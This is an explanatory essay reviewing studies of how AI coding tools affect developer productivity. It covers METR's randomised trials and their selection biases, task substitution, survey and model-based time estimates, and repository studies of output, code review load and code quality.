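Changes in the tools and in how developers use them are a harder limitation to overcome. During the trial, the developer who maintains jsdom worked with one agent on one task at a time. He said afterward that he would now run agents on all nine of his AI tasks in parallel and review one while the others worked. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, although its second trial provides only weak evidence of how much.

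## Why work with and without AI has become hard to compare

In August 2025 METR began a second trial to see whether newer tools had changed the result of its first. It used almost the same design, again deciding at random whether developers could use AI on each task. The 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results and METR's reasons for considering them unreliable.

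| | Time change | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the new intervals are consistent with no effect. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the returning developers' result and the first trial's (treating the two estimates as independent gives a p of about 0.02). AI had probably stopped slowing these developers down. It is less certain that it saved them anything like 18%, and the ten who came back may not be typical of the original sixteen.

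METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the new data as a sign of "material acceleration", while the full post calls them only very weak evidence of how large the change is. The two statements are compatible if the first is about the direction of the change rather than its size.

### Developers and tasks that never entered the trial

A growing share of developers told METR that they wouldn't want to do half of their work without AI, even if they were paid $50 an hour and chose the tasks themselves. One developer from the first trial was torn about returning because "I really like using AI!" Another compared working by hand to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

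METR thinks developers refused to take part mainly because they expected AI to save them a lot of time. Some may just have preferred working with AI because it is easier. The second trial can't distinguish developers who would be far slower without AI from those who over-rely on it and would be just as fast by hand, because neither group took part.

Lower pay probably contributed too, since the first trial had paid $150 an hour. If a developer values an hour at $100 and a task takes 18 hours longer by hand, those extra hours leave the developer $900 better off at $150 an hour and $900 worse off at $50. The pay and the tools changed at the same time, so nobody can attribute the rise in refusals to better AI alone.

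When METR surveyed the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose developers have 100 tasks that would each take an hour by hand. They submit 70 tasks on which AI saves 10% of the time and withhold 30 on which it would save 60%. The measured saving would be 10%, although the saving across all 100 tasks would be 25%.

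| | Time by hand | Time with AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 submitted tasks | 70 h | 63 h | 10% |
| 30 withheld tasks | 30 h | 12 h | 60% |
| All 100 tasks | 100 h | 75 h | 25% |

The trial splits the 70 tasks at random and correctly measures a 10% time saving on them, but the saving on all the work is 25%. A larger trial of the same kind would only narrow the interval around 10%. If the withheld tasks were also longer, taking three hours each by hand, the saving on all the work would be 38%.

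The example may exaggerate the problem, because METR's survey counted the developers who withheld tasks, not how many tasks they withheld. If 40% of developers each withheld a quarter of their work, only 10 of every 100 tasks would be missing, and the true saving in the example would be 15%. METR also thinks selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, though the missing developers probably include the most active AI users.

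The size of the bias also depends on how much time AI would actually have saved on the withheld tasks. Developers chose which tasks to withhold based on how much time they expected AI to save. In the first trial, their expectations were far too optimistic. If AI would have saved only 12% on the 30 withheld tasks, the true saving across all tasks is 10.6%, and the trial's estimate is almost right.

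In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed METR's released data and found a 6% time saving overall. The saving was 12% on tasks that developers had forecast would take at least an hour longer without AI, and 5% on the rest. Developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, but the saving was only moderately larger on the tasks they thought most suitable. The one-hour cut-off is crude, since it includes an eight-hour job that AI might shorten to seven hours and excludes a 50-minute job that AI might shorten to five minutes. TFD also chose it after some experimentation because it produced a larger difference.

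Developers varied as well, and the largest estimated saving for any developer was 25%. TFD then made a rough adjustment for selection, assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have helped them about as much as it helped the best cases in the data. That raised the estimate to about 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour a large effect and doesn't offer the figure as a best guess. Half is probably too high a share for the missing tasks, for the reason given above. But a task that shrinks from 20 hours to 2 is a 90% saving, far larger than any the adjustment assumed, so the true figure could be above or below 20%.

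### Times that no longer describe the work

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks METR assigned to that condition. Suppose a developer has ten such tasks and expects each to take an hour. Eight do, but the other two would take six hours each, and the developer abandons them. The average recorded time is one hour, but the average for all ten would have been two. METR's adjustment for forecasts doesn't correct this, because all ten forecasts were the same. The recorded times without AI are therefore too short, which makes AI appear to save less time than it does.

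Agents that run for a long time also make it hard to measure how long a task takes. Developers often worked on something unrelated while they waited, and some told METR they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. If a developer runs three agents at once for an hour and gives each task 20 minutes of attention, they could report either an hour or 20 minutes per task. If each task would have taken an hour by hand, the first answer implies that AI saved no time and the second that it saved two-thirds. Twenty minutes is closer to the truth, but it may leave out time lost switching between tasks.

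Developers also said that the finished work differed when they used AI, for example in code quality or in the number of tests and amount of documentation they wrote. Completion times don't measure these differences, so they understate the benefit of AI when the work is better and overstate it when the code is worse.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on AI's effect on these developers' productivity. This seems right for the time a given task takes, because refusals, withheld tasks and abandoned tasks all tend to make the measured savings too small. It is less clear whether this holds for the value of what developers produce, because some said they now attempt different kinds of tasks, chosen to suit the agents.

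### When AI changes which tasks people do

METR (2026) calls this task substitution. When a task becomes cheap, people do more of it, including some work that they would never have done by hand. The saving then depends on which list of tasks the researcher uses. METR's note on the subject distinguishes three measures of uplift, the factor by which AI raises productivity:

- Uplift on old tasks is the time that a typical day's work from before AI took by hand, divided by the time the same work takes with AI.
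- Uplift on new tasks is the time that a typical day's work from after AI would take by hand, divided by the time it takes with AI.
- Uplift in value is the value produced with AI divided by the value produced without it, when people can choose their tasks freely in both cases.

In METR's example, an engineer works eight hours a day. Without AI, a document and a pull request each take one hour, and the engineer writes four of each. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and so now produces four documents and eight pull requests a day.

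The old day's work would take 4 + 2, or 6, hours with AI, so uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or 1.33. The new day's work would take 4 + 8, or 12, hours by hand, so uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or 1.5. The uplift in value depends on what the extra pull requests are worth. METR uses the formula

value = √(documents × pull requests)

which makes each additional pull request worth less than the one before unless documents increase too. Value rises from √16 to √32, a factor of 1.41.

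The gap grows as AI gets faster. In a second example, a pull request takes five hours by hand and one with AI.

| | Pull requests 2 times as fast | Pull requests 5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Uplift in value | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Uplift on new tasks | 1.50 | 3.00 |

The same ordering appears in price indices. If the price of chicken falls, the savings on a family's old shopping list understate the benefit, because the family can now switch to more chicken. The savings on its new shopping list overstate the benefit, because the family would not have bought so much chicken at the old price.

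METR calls a task that people do only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, gives examples from the office, including a tool for drawing the dependencies between tasks in a project and a complete redo of a project's statistical methods for a single sanity check. Kwa reasons that if AI makes such work 25 times as fast, it should be worth at least 4% of what the time needed to do it by hand would suggest, since otherwise people would spend the time on something better. The work could still be worth much less than the time by hand suggests.

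The ordering holds only if people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly. METR's first trial is a reason to doubt that they do. Developers who wrongly believe that AI speeds up a kind of work may do more of it and produce less value overall.

METR's trials don't fit neatly into any of the three measures. Developers knew they might have to do any given task without AI, so they probably submitted a mix of tasks they would have done before AI and tasks they do now.

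### Alternatives to METR's design

Other methods avoid some of these biases, but each one adds its own.

| Method | What it avoids | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Nobody has to work without AI, and researchers can ask about value | People misjudge AI's effect, and those who reply may be unusual |
| Model's estimate of the time by hand | Nobody has to work without AI or judge their own speed | The model makes errors, and cheap extra work counts in full |
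| Short, intensive trial | More people accept and finish the work without AI | A few unusual days stand in for ordinary work |
| One fixed task for everyone | Nobody can withhold or swap tasks | The task may not resemble people's real work |
| Randomising people | Nobody decides task by task what to risk doing by hand | Keen users may refuse to join, and differences between people add noise |

### Asking about speed and value

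Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 129 academics or PhD students. It asked how much faster AI made their tasks and asked about value in three ways. One of the value questions was how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to hire to replace them. The median answer was 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the question.

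Task substitution could explain this gap. Suppose a researcher spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week building a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand, and works on everything else at the old speed. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 156 hours (36 + 120), so the researcher looks 3.9 times as fast. If the website is only a convenience, the value of the week's work has hardly changed. METR was surprised that the gap between the two answers wasn't larger.

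The value answers are probably too high as well. Seven people reported gains of at least 10 times on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, gave lower answers than any other group. Looking back at March 2025, the median respondent estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. At the time, the developers in METR's trial believed AI was speeding them up by about as much, but it was slowing them down. The two groups did different work, but the similarity is a reason to be wary of respondents' estimate that AI doubled the value of their work in March 2026.

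A survey reaches people who would refuse to join a trial, but only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may mostly be people with strong views about AI. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review, found a similar difference across the wider literature, where positive effects were more common in people's perceptions than in objective measurements.

### Having a model estimate the time by hand

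Researchers can use a language model, rather than developers' own estimates, to judge how long work would have taken without AI. Amy Deng of METR (2026) tried this with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff produced in January 2026. GPT-5 read a shortened version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the parts that succeeded. Deng compared these estimates with the time the staff spent, which she measured by counting the ten-minute windows in which they typed at least one message.

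The savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times across people. The person with the highest savings averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Deng suggests that METR's trial may understate what AI can do because its developers worked on one issue at a time.

But she treats the figures as a soft upper bound. The model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of staff estimates, but the check covered only 34 cases, and the model's estimate was higher in most of them. When someone silently gave up and closed the session, the model tended to count the task as a success. In a sample of eight pull requests by one person, about 47% of the estimated time by hand was for work that the person wouldn't have done without AI. The ten-minute windows probably inflate the savings too, because half an hour spent reading the agent's code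 without typing appears as no time at all.

The transcripts also leave out the rest of the working day. Suppose someone spends four hours coding at 4 times the old speed and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same work would have taken 16 + 4, or 20, hours, so the uplift over the whole eight-hour day is 2.5. The uplift is smaller when measured on the work the person did before AI. If they also coded for four hours and met for four hours then, that day's work would now take 1 + 4, or 5, hours, an uplift of 1.6.

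Epoch AI, a research group, applied a similar method to finished code. It studied 41 core contributors to the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had three models estimate how long each merged pull request would have taken one engineer by hand. Contributors produced code estimated at 24 hours or more of manual work on 0.7% of their working days in the third quarter of 2025 and on 8.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

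A day credited with more than 24 hours of work doesn't prove uplift, because the estimates may be much too high. On the median pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, and if the models overestimate by that factor, 24 estimated hours are really 9.6. Epoch AI also divided each pull request's hours among the days on which its author had committed code, so if the author worked for three days and committed everything on the last, all the hours counted towards that day. The rise in estimated hours is more informative than their level, because these errors would have to grow over time to produce a rise. Even so, Epoch AI treats the hours only as an upper bound on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

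### Other ways to run a trial

METR has considered running a shorter, more intensive trial, possibly with higher pay. Developers who won't give up AI for months might do so for a week, and might be more willing to finish the tasks. But if they still choose which tasks to submit, they can save the work that suits AI until the week is over, which is easier than postponing it for months.

A fixed task prevents this. In METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published in November 2026, everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

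Everyone in the pilot had AI, so keen users had no reason to refuse to take part. However, this means the pilot compares two models rather than work with and without AI. The total speed-up with Fable 5 would be 1.8 times if Opus 4.6 didn't help at all with this task, and about 3.6 times if Opus 4.6 already made people twice as fast. Researchers could repeat the comparison with each new model and multiply the results, but they would still need at least one measurement without AI, and the script would have to stay representative of the work people do.

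Researchers can also randomise people, so that each participant works either with AI or without it throughout. Participants then don't have to decide whether to risk having to do a particular task without AI, but someone who would dislike doing half of their work by hand will dislike doing all of it by hand even more. The design also needs many more people, because nobody works under both conditions and differences between people make the result imprecise, as in the Google trial. According to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), some field experiments that gave AI to randomly chosen developers found no significant change in the number of merged pull requests, while another found a significant increase.

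Keeping the comparison group away from AI is also hard. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial that began in March 2026 with quantitative researchers who hadn't yet adopted coding agents. Four hundred of them, chosen at random, received Claude Code. After six months, they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but hadn't submitted or posted more papers. Six months may have been too short to produce more papers, but the extra projects may also have been ones that weren't worth starting before.

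The control group could use AI too, and 25% of them used it to clean data, compared with 34% of those with free access. The trial therefore measures the effect of offering a tool, which can be much smaller than the effect of using it. For example, if AI cut the time spent cleaning data by 30%, and the only effect of free access was that 9 more people in every 100 used it, free access would cut the average time by 2.7%.

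Whole companies usually have no comparison group. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the assessment as finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Researchers can compare a company with its own past without asking anyone to give up AI, but they then have to separate AI's contribution from everything else that changed. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

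## What company and repository records show about output and review

GitHub and similar services record every commit, pull request and review, so researchers can follow thousands of developers as they start using AI. The main difficulty is separating the effect of AI from the effects of other changes, such as new staff or an easier project.

### Comparing adopters with everyone else

Researchers usually use a difference-in-differences design to estimate the effect of adopting an assistant. They measure how much adopters' output changed and remove the change over the same months among people who hadn't adopted. Suppose adopters go from 20 pull requests a month to 30, while the others go from 20 to 24. Adopters' output grew by a factor of 1.5 and the others' by 1.2, so the estimated effect is 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25, or 25% more pull requests.

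People adopt AI assistants at different times, so late adopters can serve as a comparison for early ones until they adopt too. Using early adopters as the comparison for late ones is risky, because if the early adopters are still improving, the late adopters' gain will look too small.

The design depends on parallel trends, meaning that without AI both groups would have changed at the same rate. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together before adoption, but that doesn't rule out the effect of another change that began at the same time. For example, a team might start working weekends to meet a deadline just as it adopts an agent.

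The comparison group may also be using AI. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of coding agents, such as instruction files and agents credited as co-authors, and estimated that 22% to 29% had adopted one by February 2026. Developers can turn off some of these traces, and completion tools leave none. Undetected AI use in the comparison group usually makes the measured effect too small.

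Randomised field experiments don't need the parallel-trends assumption. In the best-known ones, Cui, Demirer and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot at three companies, and developers with access completed about 26% more tasks. The result is now mainly of historical interest because they tested an early version that only offered code completion.

### More code, but few more finished features

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The records came from 718 companies and covered January 2021 to March 2026. Chen and Stratton compared companies that adopted AI early with those that adopted it late or not at all, separately for agents and for older completion and chat tools.

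| Change after a company adopts | Completion and chat tools | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | Small, not significant | Small, not significant |

They measured finished work by counting tasks marked as resolved in Jira, a program companies use to track tasks. In these data, a task is marked as resolved once its code is in use. For agents, the estimates rule out an increase in output of more than 12%. A gain of 8%, for example, is still possible and would be worthwhile for most companies, but it would be much smaller than the increase in code.

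Bigger tasks don't seem to explain this. Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each task, and found no change in the average predicted time.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar gap among more than 100,000 GitHub developers, but with far larger effects on code. Completion tools raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

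| Measure | Output with all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The two studies report different increases in commits (20% and 180%) partly because they define adoption differently. Chen and Stratton count a whole company as an adopter, including employees who hardly use the tool. If a fifth of a company's developers use agents and each doubles their commits, the company's total rises by only 20%.

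Demirer and colleagues followed individual developers, who chose when to start using AI tools. Someone who installs an agent in the week they begin a big project would have made more commits anyway. To limit this problem, the researchers matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active over the previous 12 weeks. They took these matches from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people were secretly using AI, but this assumes the two years were otherwise alike. As a check, they ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI.

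### Why the gains shrink on the way to users

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort. Code needs a person to review it, for example, and reviewed code needs a person to prepare a release. How much extra code helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Their estimate is 0.25, which is low. In a simplified version where both inputs matter equally, a stage produces

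output = (½ × *A*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is what arrives from the stage before, *H* is human effort, and both start at 1. If AI doubles *A* and nobody works harder, output rises by 21%. If AI multiplies *A* by ten, output rises by 26%, and even an unlimited supply of code would add no more than that. At a second stage of the same kind, the 21% shrinks to 9%.

The model fits the pattern, but so do other explanations. Developers may use agents for projects that nobody needed enough to write by hand, a form of task substitution. Counting releases also misses changes in how much each one contains. A project that releases monthly will still publish twelve versions a year if AI doubles what goes into each one, so the 30% may understate the gain.

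Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps had risen in three of them and changed little in the fourth, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch hadn't risen in any. A growing share of new apps didn't attract even a modest audience. Some may be bad, and others may be good but undiscovered. People also have limited time for apps, so total use could stay flat even if the apps improved.

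### How the writer's gain becomes the reviewer's cost

Suppose a team makes 10 changes a week, each of which takes 4 hours to write and half an hour to review, for a total of 45 hours. An agent then halves the writing time, but reviews take 36 minutes because the changes are longer and their authors know them less well. Each change now takes 2.6 hours, so the team can make about 17 changes in the same 45 hours, a large gain despite the slower reviews.

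However, this depends on everyone sharing the reviewing. If only two senior developers know the code well enough to review it, and they can spare 5 hours a week between them, they can review only 8 changes, fewer than the team made before. The rest have to wait or be merged with less review. When one developer saves time by accepting a long change unread, someone else may lose time as a result.

Chen and Stratton's data are consistent with a bottleneck in review. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The researchers conclude that review keeps the extra code from becoming extra output. The timing supports this conclusion, but there could also be bottlenecks elsewhere, such as in deciding what to build.

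Jellyfish's account of an earlier version of the paper, which covered 500 companies, was more positive. It wrote that code quality didn't seem to be suffering and that pull requests in its own data were taking less time. The problems in the August version appear with agents, so the spread of agents between the two versions may explain the change.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

Reviewers at one mid-sized software company faced an especially steep increase in pull requests. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April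 2026.

AI probably didn't cause all of that rise. When He and colleagues compared adopters with coworkers in the same month, their main estimate was a gain of 46% at April 2026 levels of use. About 12% came when a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. They are cautious about the part that built up, because productive developers also accumulate more use. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods underestimate the gain, because they attribute all of the steep company-wide rise in early 2026 to the date rather than to AI.

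Developers can reach a target like this by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, but the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. This is only limited evidence against splitting, because agents often write more lines for the same job. The timing is more convincing, since output barely changed when the officer announced the target and rose as each developer started using AI.

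The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers down on large projects about ten years old. Monthly spending on Claude Code also rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026.

The total number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

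| Share of pull requests | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The company kept up by letting AI tools do much of the reviewing, and late in the period it also began approving some changes automatically. When people reviewed pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written, these took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging than the same author's other pull requests of similar size in the same month. Reviewers wrote about 9% more comments on them but didn't ask for more rounds of changes.

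The share of reverts, pull requests that undo an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly. He and his colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but say it can't rule out slower damage. They are right to be cautious, since the company had unlimited AI budgets and many new repositories, and even there nobody measured what the extra code achieved.

### Whether agents make reviewers less careful

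Reviewers might be writing fewer comments because they are overloaded, because they trust agents too much, or because the code has improved. Agents may not be the cause, since Awan found that reviews also became more permissive in repositories without them.

The only large change Awan linked to agents was that pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer. Awan counts this as extra documentation work by developers, but agents can write descriptions themselves, so the longer text may have taken developers no effort. It also gives reviewers more to read.

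Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used the same collection of agent-written pull requests in *Habituation at the Gate* and reached a more worrying conclusion. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed agents' work at least ten times. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's history to 36.8% in the second half. Comments fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

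In January 2025, the same group of reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' work and 37.8% of humans' work. By June, their approval rate for humans had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 points below their rate for agents. Yu and colleagues think the reviewers had become used to agents and were inspecting the agents' code less closely.

That reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues did not measure the quality of the agents' code, so reviewers may have been right to approve more of it. They rely on the finding that people who approved more also commented less. But GitHub makes reviewers choose between approving, requesting changes and just commenting, and people with something to say often choose one of the last two. Approvals and comments would then move in opposite directions even if everyone read just as carefully.

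The two studies can both be right. Awan tested whether adopters' reviewing changed more than other people's, while Yu and colleagues compared how people treat agents' and humans' code. Adopters could become easier on agents and harder on humans, and their average would still look much like everyone else's. Neither study measured how many faults reviewers missed, so neither shows whether exposure to agents causes carelessness.

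Missing reviews may also be concentrated among particular people. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI had a human review, and the rate for those with traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for most of it. The rate fell below 30% for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. But only about 50% of their pull requests had a review in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so their work was already reviewed less than others'.

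### What happens to the code over months

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examined code quality in 806 open-source repositories that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. The researchers dated adoption from when a Cursor settings file first appeared in each repository, and matched these projects with 1,380 similar ones that had no such file.

In the first month after adoption, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but the gain was gone after two months. Over the whole period after adoption, lines added rose by an average of 29% and commits by 3%, though the increase in commits was not statistically significant. Static-analysis warnings, which come from a program that scans code for likely problems, rose by 30%. Cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, rose by 42%. Both increases lasted,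 and growth alone shouldn't explain them because the researchers adjusted for project size.

A further analysis suggested that more warnings and complexity in one month led to fewer added lines later. If so, AI helps a project write code faster at first, but the code becomes harder to work with and the speed advantage disappears.

A simpler explanation for part of this pattern is that some developers may have stopped using Cursor. A settings file shows only that somebody tried it. If a developer uses it heavily for two months and then stops, the number of lines added each month returns to normal, but total complexity stays high because the code is still there. Brief use would therefore produce a short burst of speed and a lasting rise in complexity, even if complexity never slowed anyone down.

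*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) repeated the study with a wider range of agents. It separated projects whose first visible AI tool was an agent from those that had already used an editor with AI built in.

| Average change after adopting agents | Agent was the first AI tool (401 projects) | Project already used an AI editor (117 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
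| Lines added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Cognitive complexity | +35% | +43% |

Projects that already used an AI editor seem to have had the added complexity without the benefit. However, their complexity was already above the expected level two months before they adopted agents, so something other than the agents, such as the editor, may have raised it. This group also had only 73 comparison projects. The result for the 401 projects is more reliable, although Agarwal and colleagues found some unexplained differences before adoption there too.

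By contrast, the gain at the company He and colleagues studied was still growing after nine months. That company recorded who was using AI and paid for as much use as they wanted, while the open-source data don't show whether developers kept using it. The company's data also run into 2026 and include better models. But He and colleagues didn't measure complexity, so the company may have the same problem without knowing it.

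### What each quality measure misses

Researchers have to judge quality from traces that people and programs leave behind, and most of these depend on how carefully someone looked.

| Measure | What it records | What laxer review tends to do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Revert | Somebody undid a merged change | Raises it only if people notice the extra faults later |
| Review comment | A reviewer had something to say | Lowers it, so the code looks cleaner |
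| Surviving line | Nobody has removed the line so far | Raises it, so the code looks better |
| Static-analysis warning | A program found a suspicious pattern | Leaves more warnings in place, so the code looks worse |

Revert rates, comment counts and line survival can look good because reviewers missed faults. Suppose a team makes 100 changes, 20 of them faulty. Careful reviewers catch 15 of the faulty changes, and 2 of the 5 they miss are later noticed and reverted, which leaves 3 in the code. Careless reviewers catch only 5 and miss 15. If people also pay less attention after the merge, they may again revert only 2, which leaves 13. The revert rate is 2% in both cases, and the careless team has fewer comments and more surviving lines. The survival rates of agent-written code in logged sessions have the same weakness.

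Reverts are also a poor measure because developers can repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. At the company with the target, bug fixes grew by a factor of 2.6, while all pull requests grew by a factor of 1.8. The extra fixes may have dealt with old bugs or new ones from AI. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature, but this check misses bugs that appear later or that a colleague fixes.

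Although the revert rate was flat, the number of reverts per developer grew by a factor of 1.4. He et al. report that AI-labelled pull requests were less likely to be reverts, meaning that they less often undid another change. This doesn't show that AI-labelled pull requests were themselves reverted less often.

Scanner warnings are the measure least affected by lax review, because scanners apply the same rules however carefully people review the code. But scanners also raise false alarms and miss some problems, such as a deleted security check.

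In *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026) show how far the measures can diverge. The Google researchers followed 3.52 million code changes at a large technology company from April 2025 to April 2026. The company's tools record whether a person or an AI wrote each piece of code as it is added, so the researchers did not have to infer this from traces.

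According to LeadDev's *AI code is correct and still costs you more* (2026), people were less likely to revert AI-written changes in C++ than human-written ones. But the AI-written changes drew 1.39 times as many comments and 1.92 times as many blocking discussions, which a developer has to settle before merging. Tran and colleagues found that the AI code also used 5–8% more computing resources when running, because it copied data more often than necessary and used hand-written loops where faster library functions existed. Developers don't revert a change for being slightly slow, but 5% more computing is expensive at a company with billions of users.

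The extra comments are hard to interpret. The code may have needed more correction, or reviewers may have looked harder because they knew an AI had written it. If they did look harder, the low revert rate could be due to their work as much as the AI's. A company that cut back on review because of that rate could then see it rise.

Thoroughly checking a small random sample would help here too, because the number of faults found wouldn't depend on how busy the original reviewers had been.
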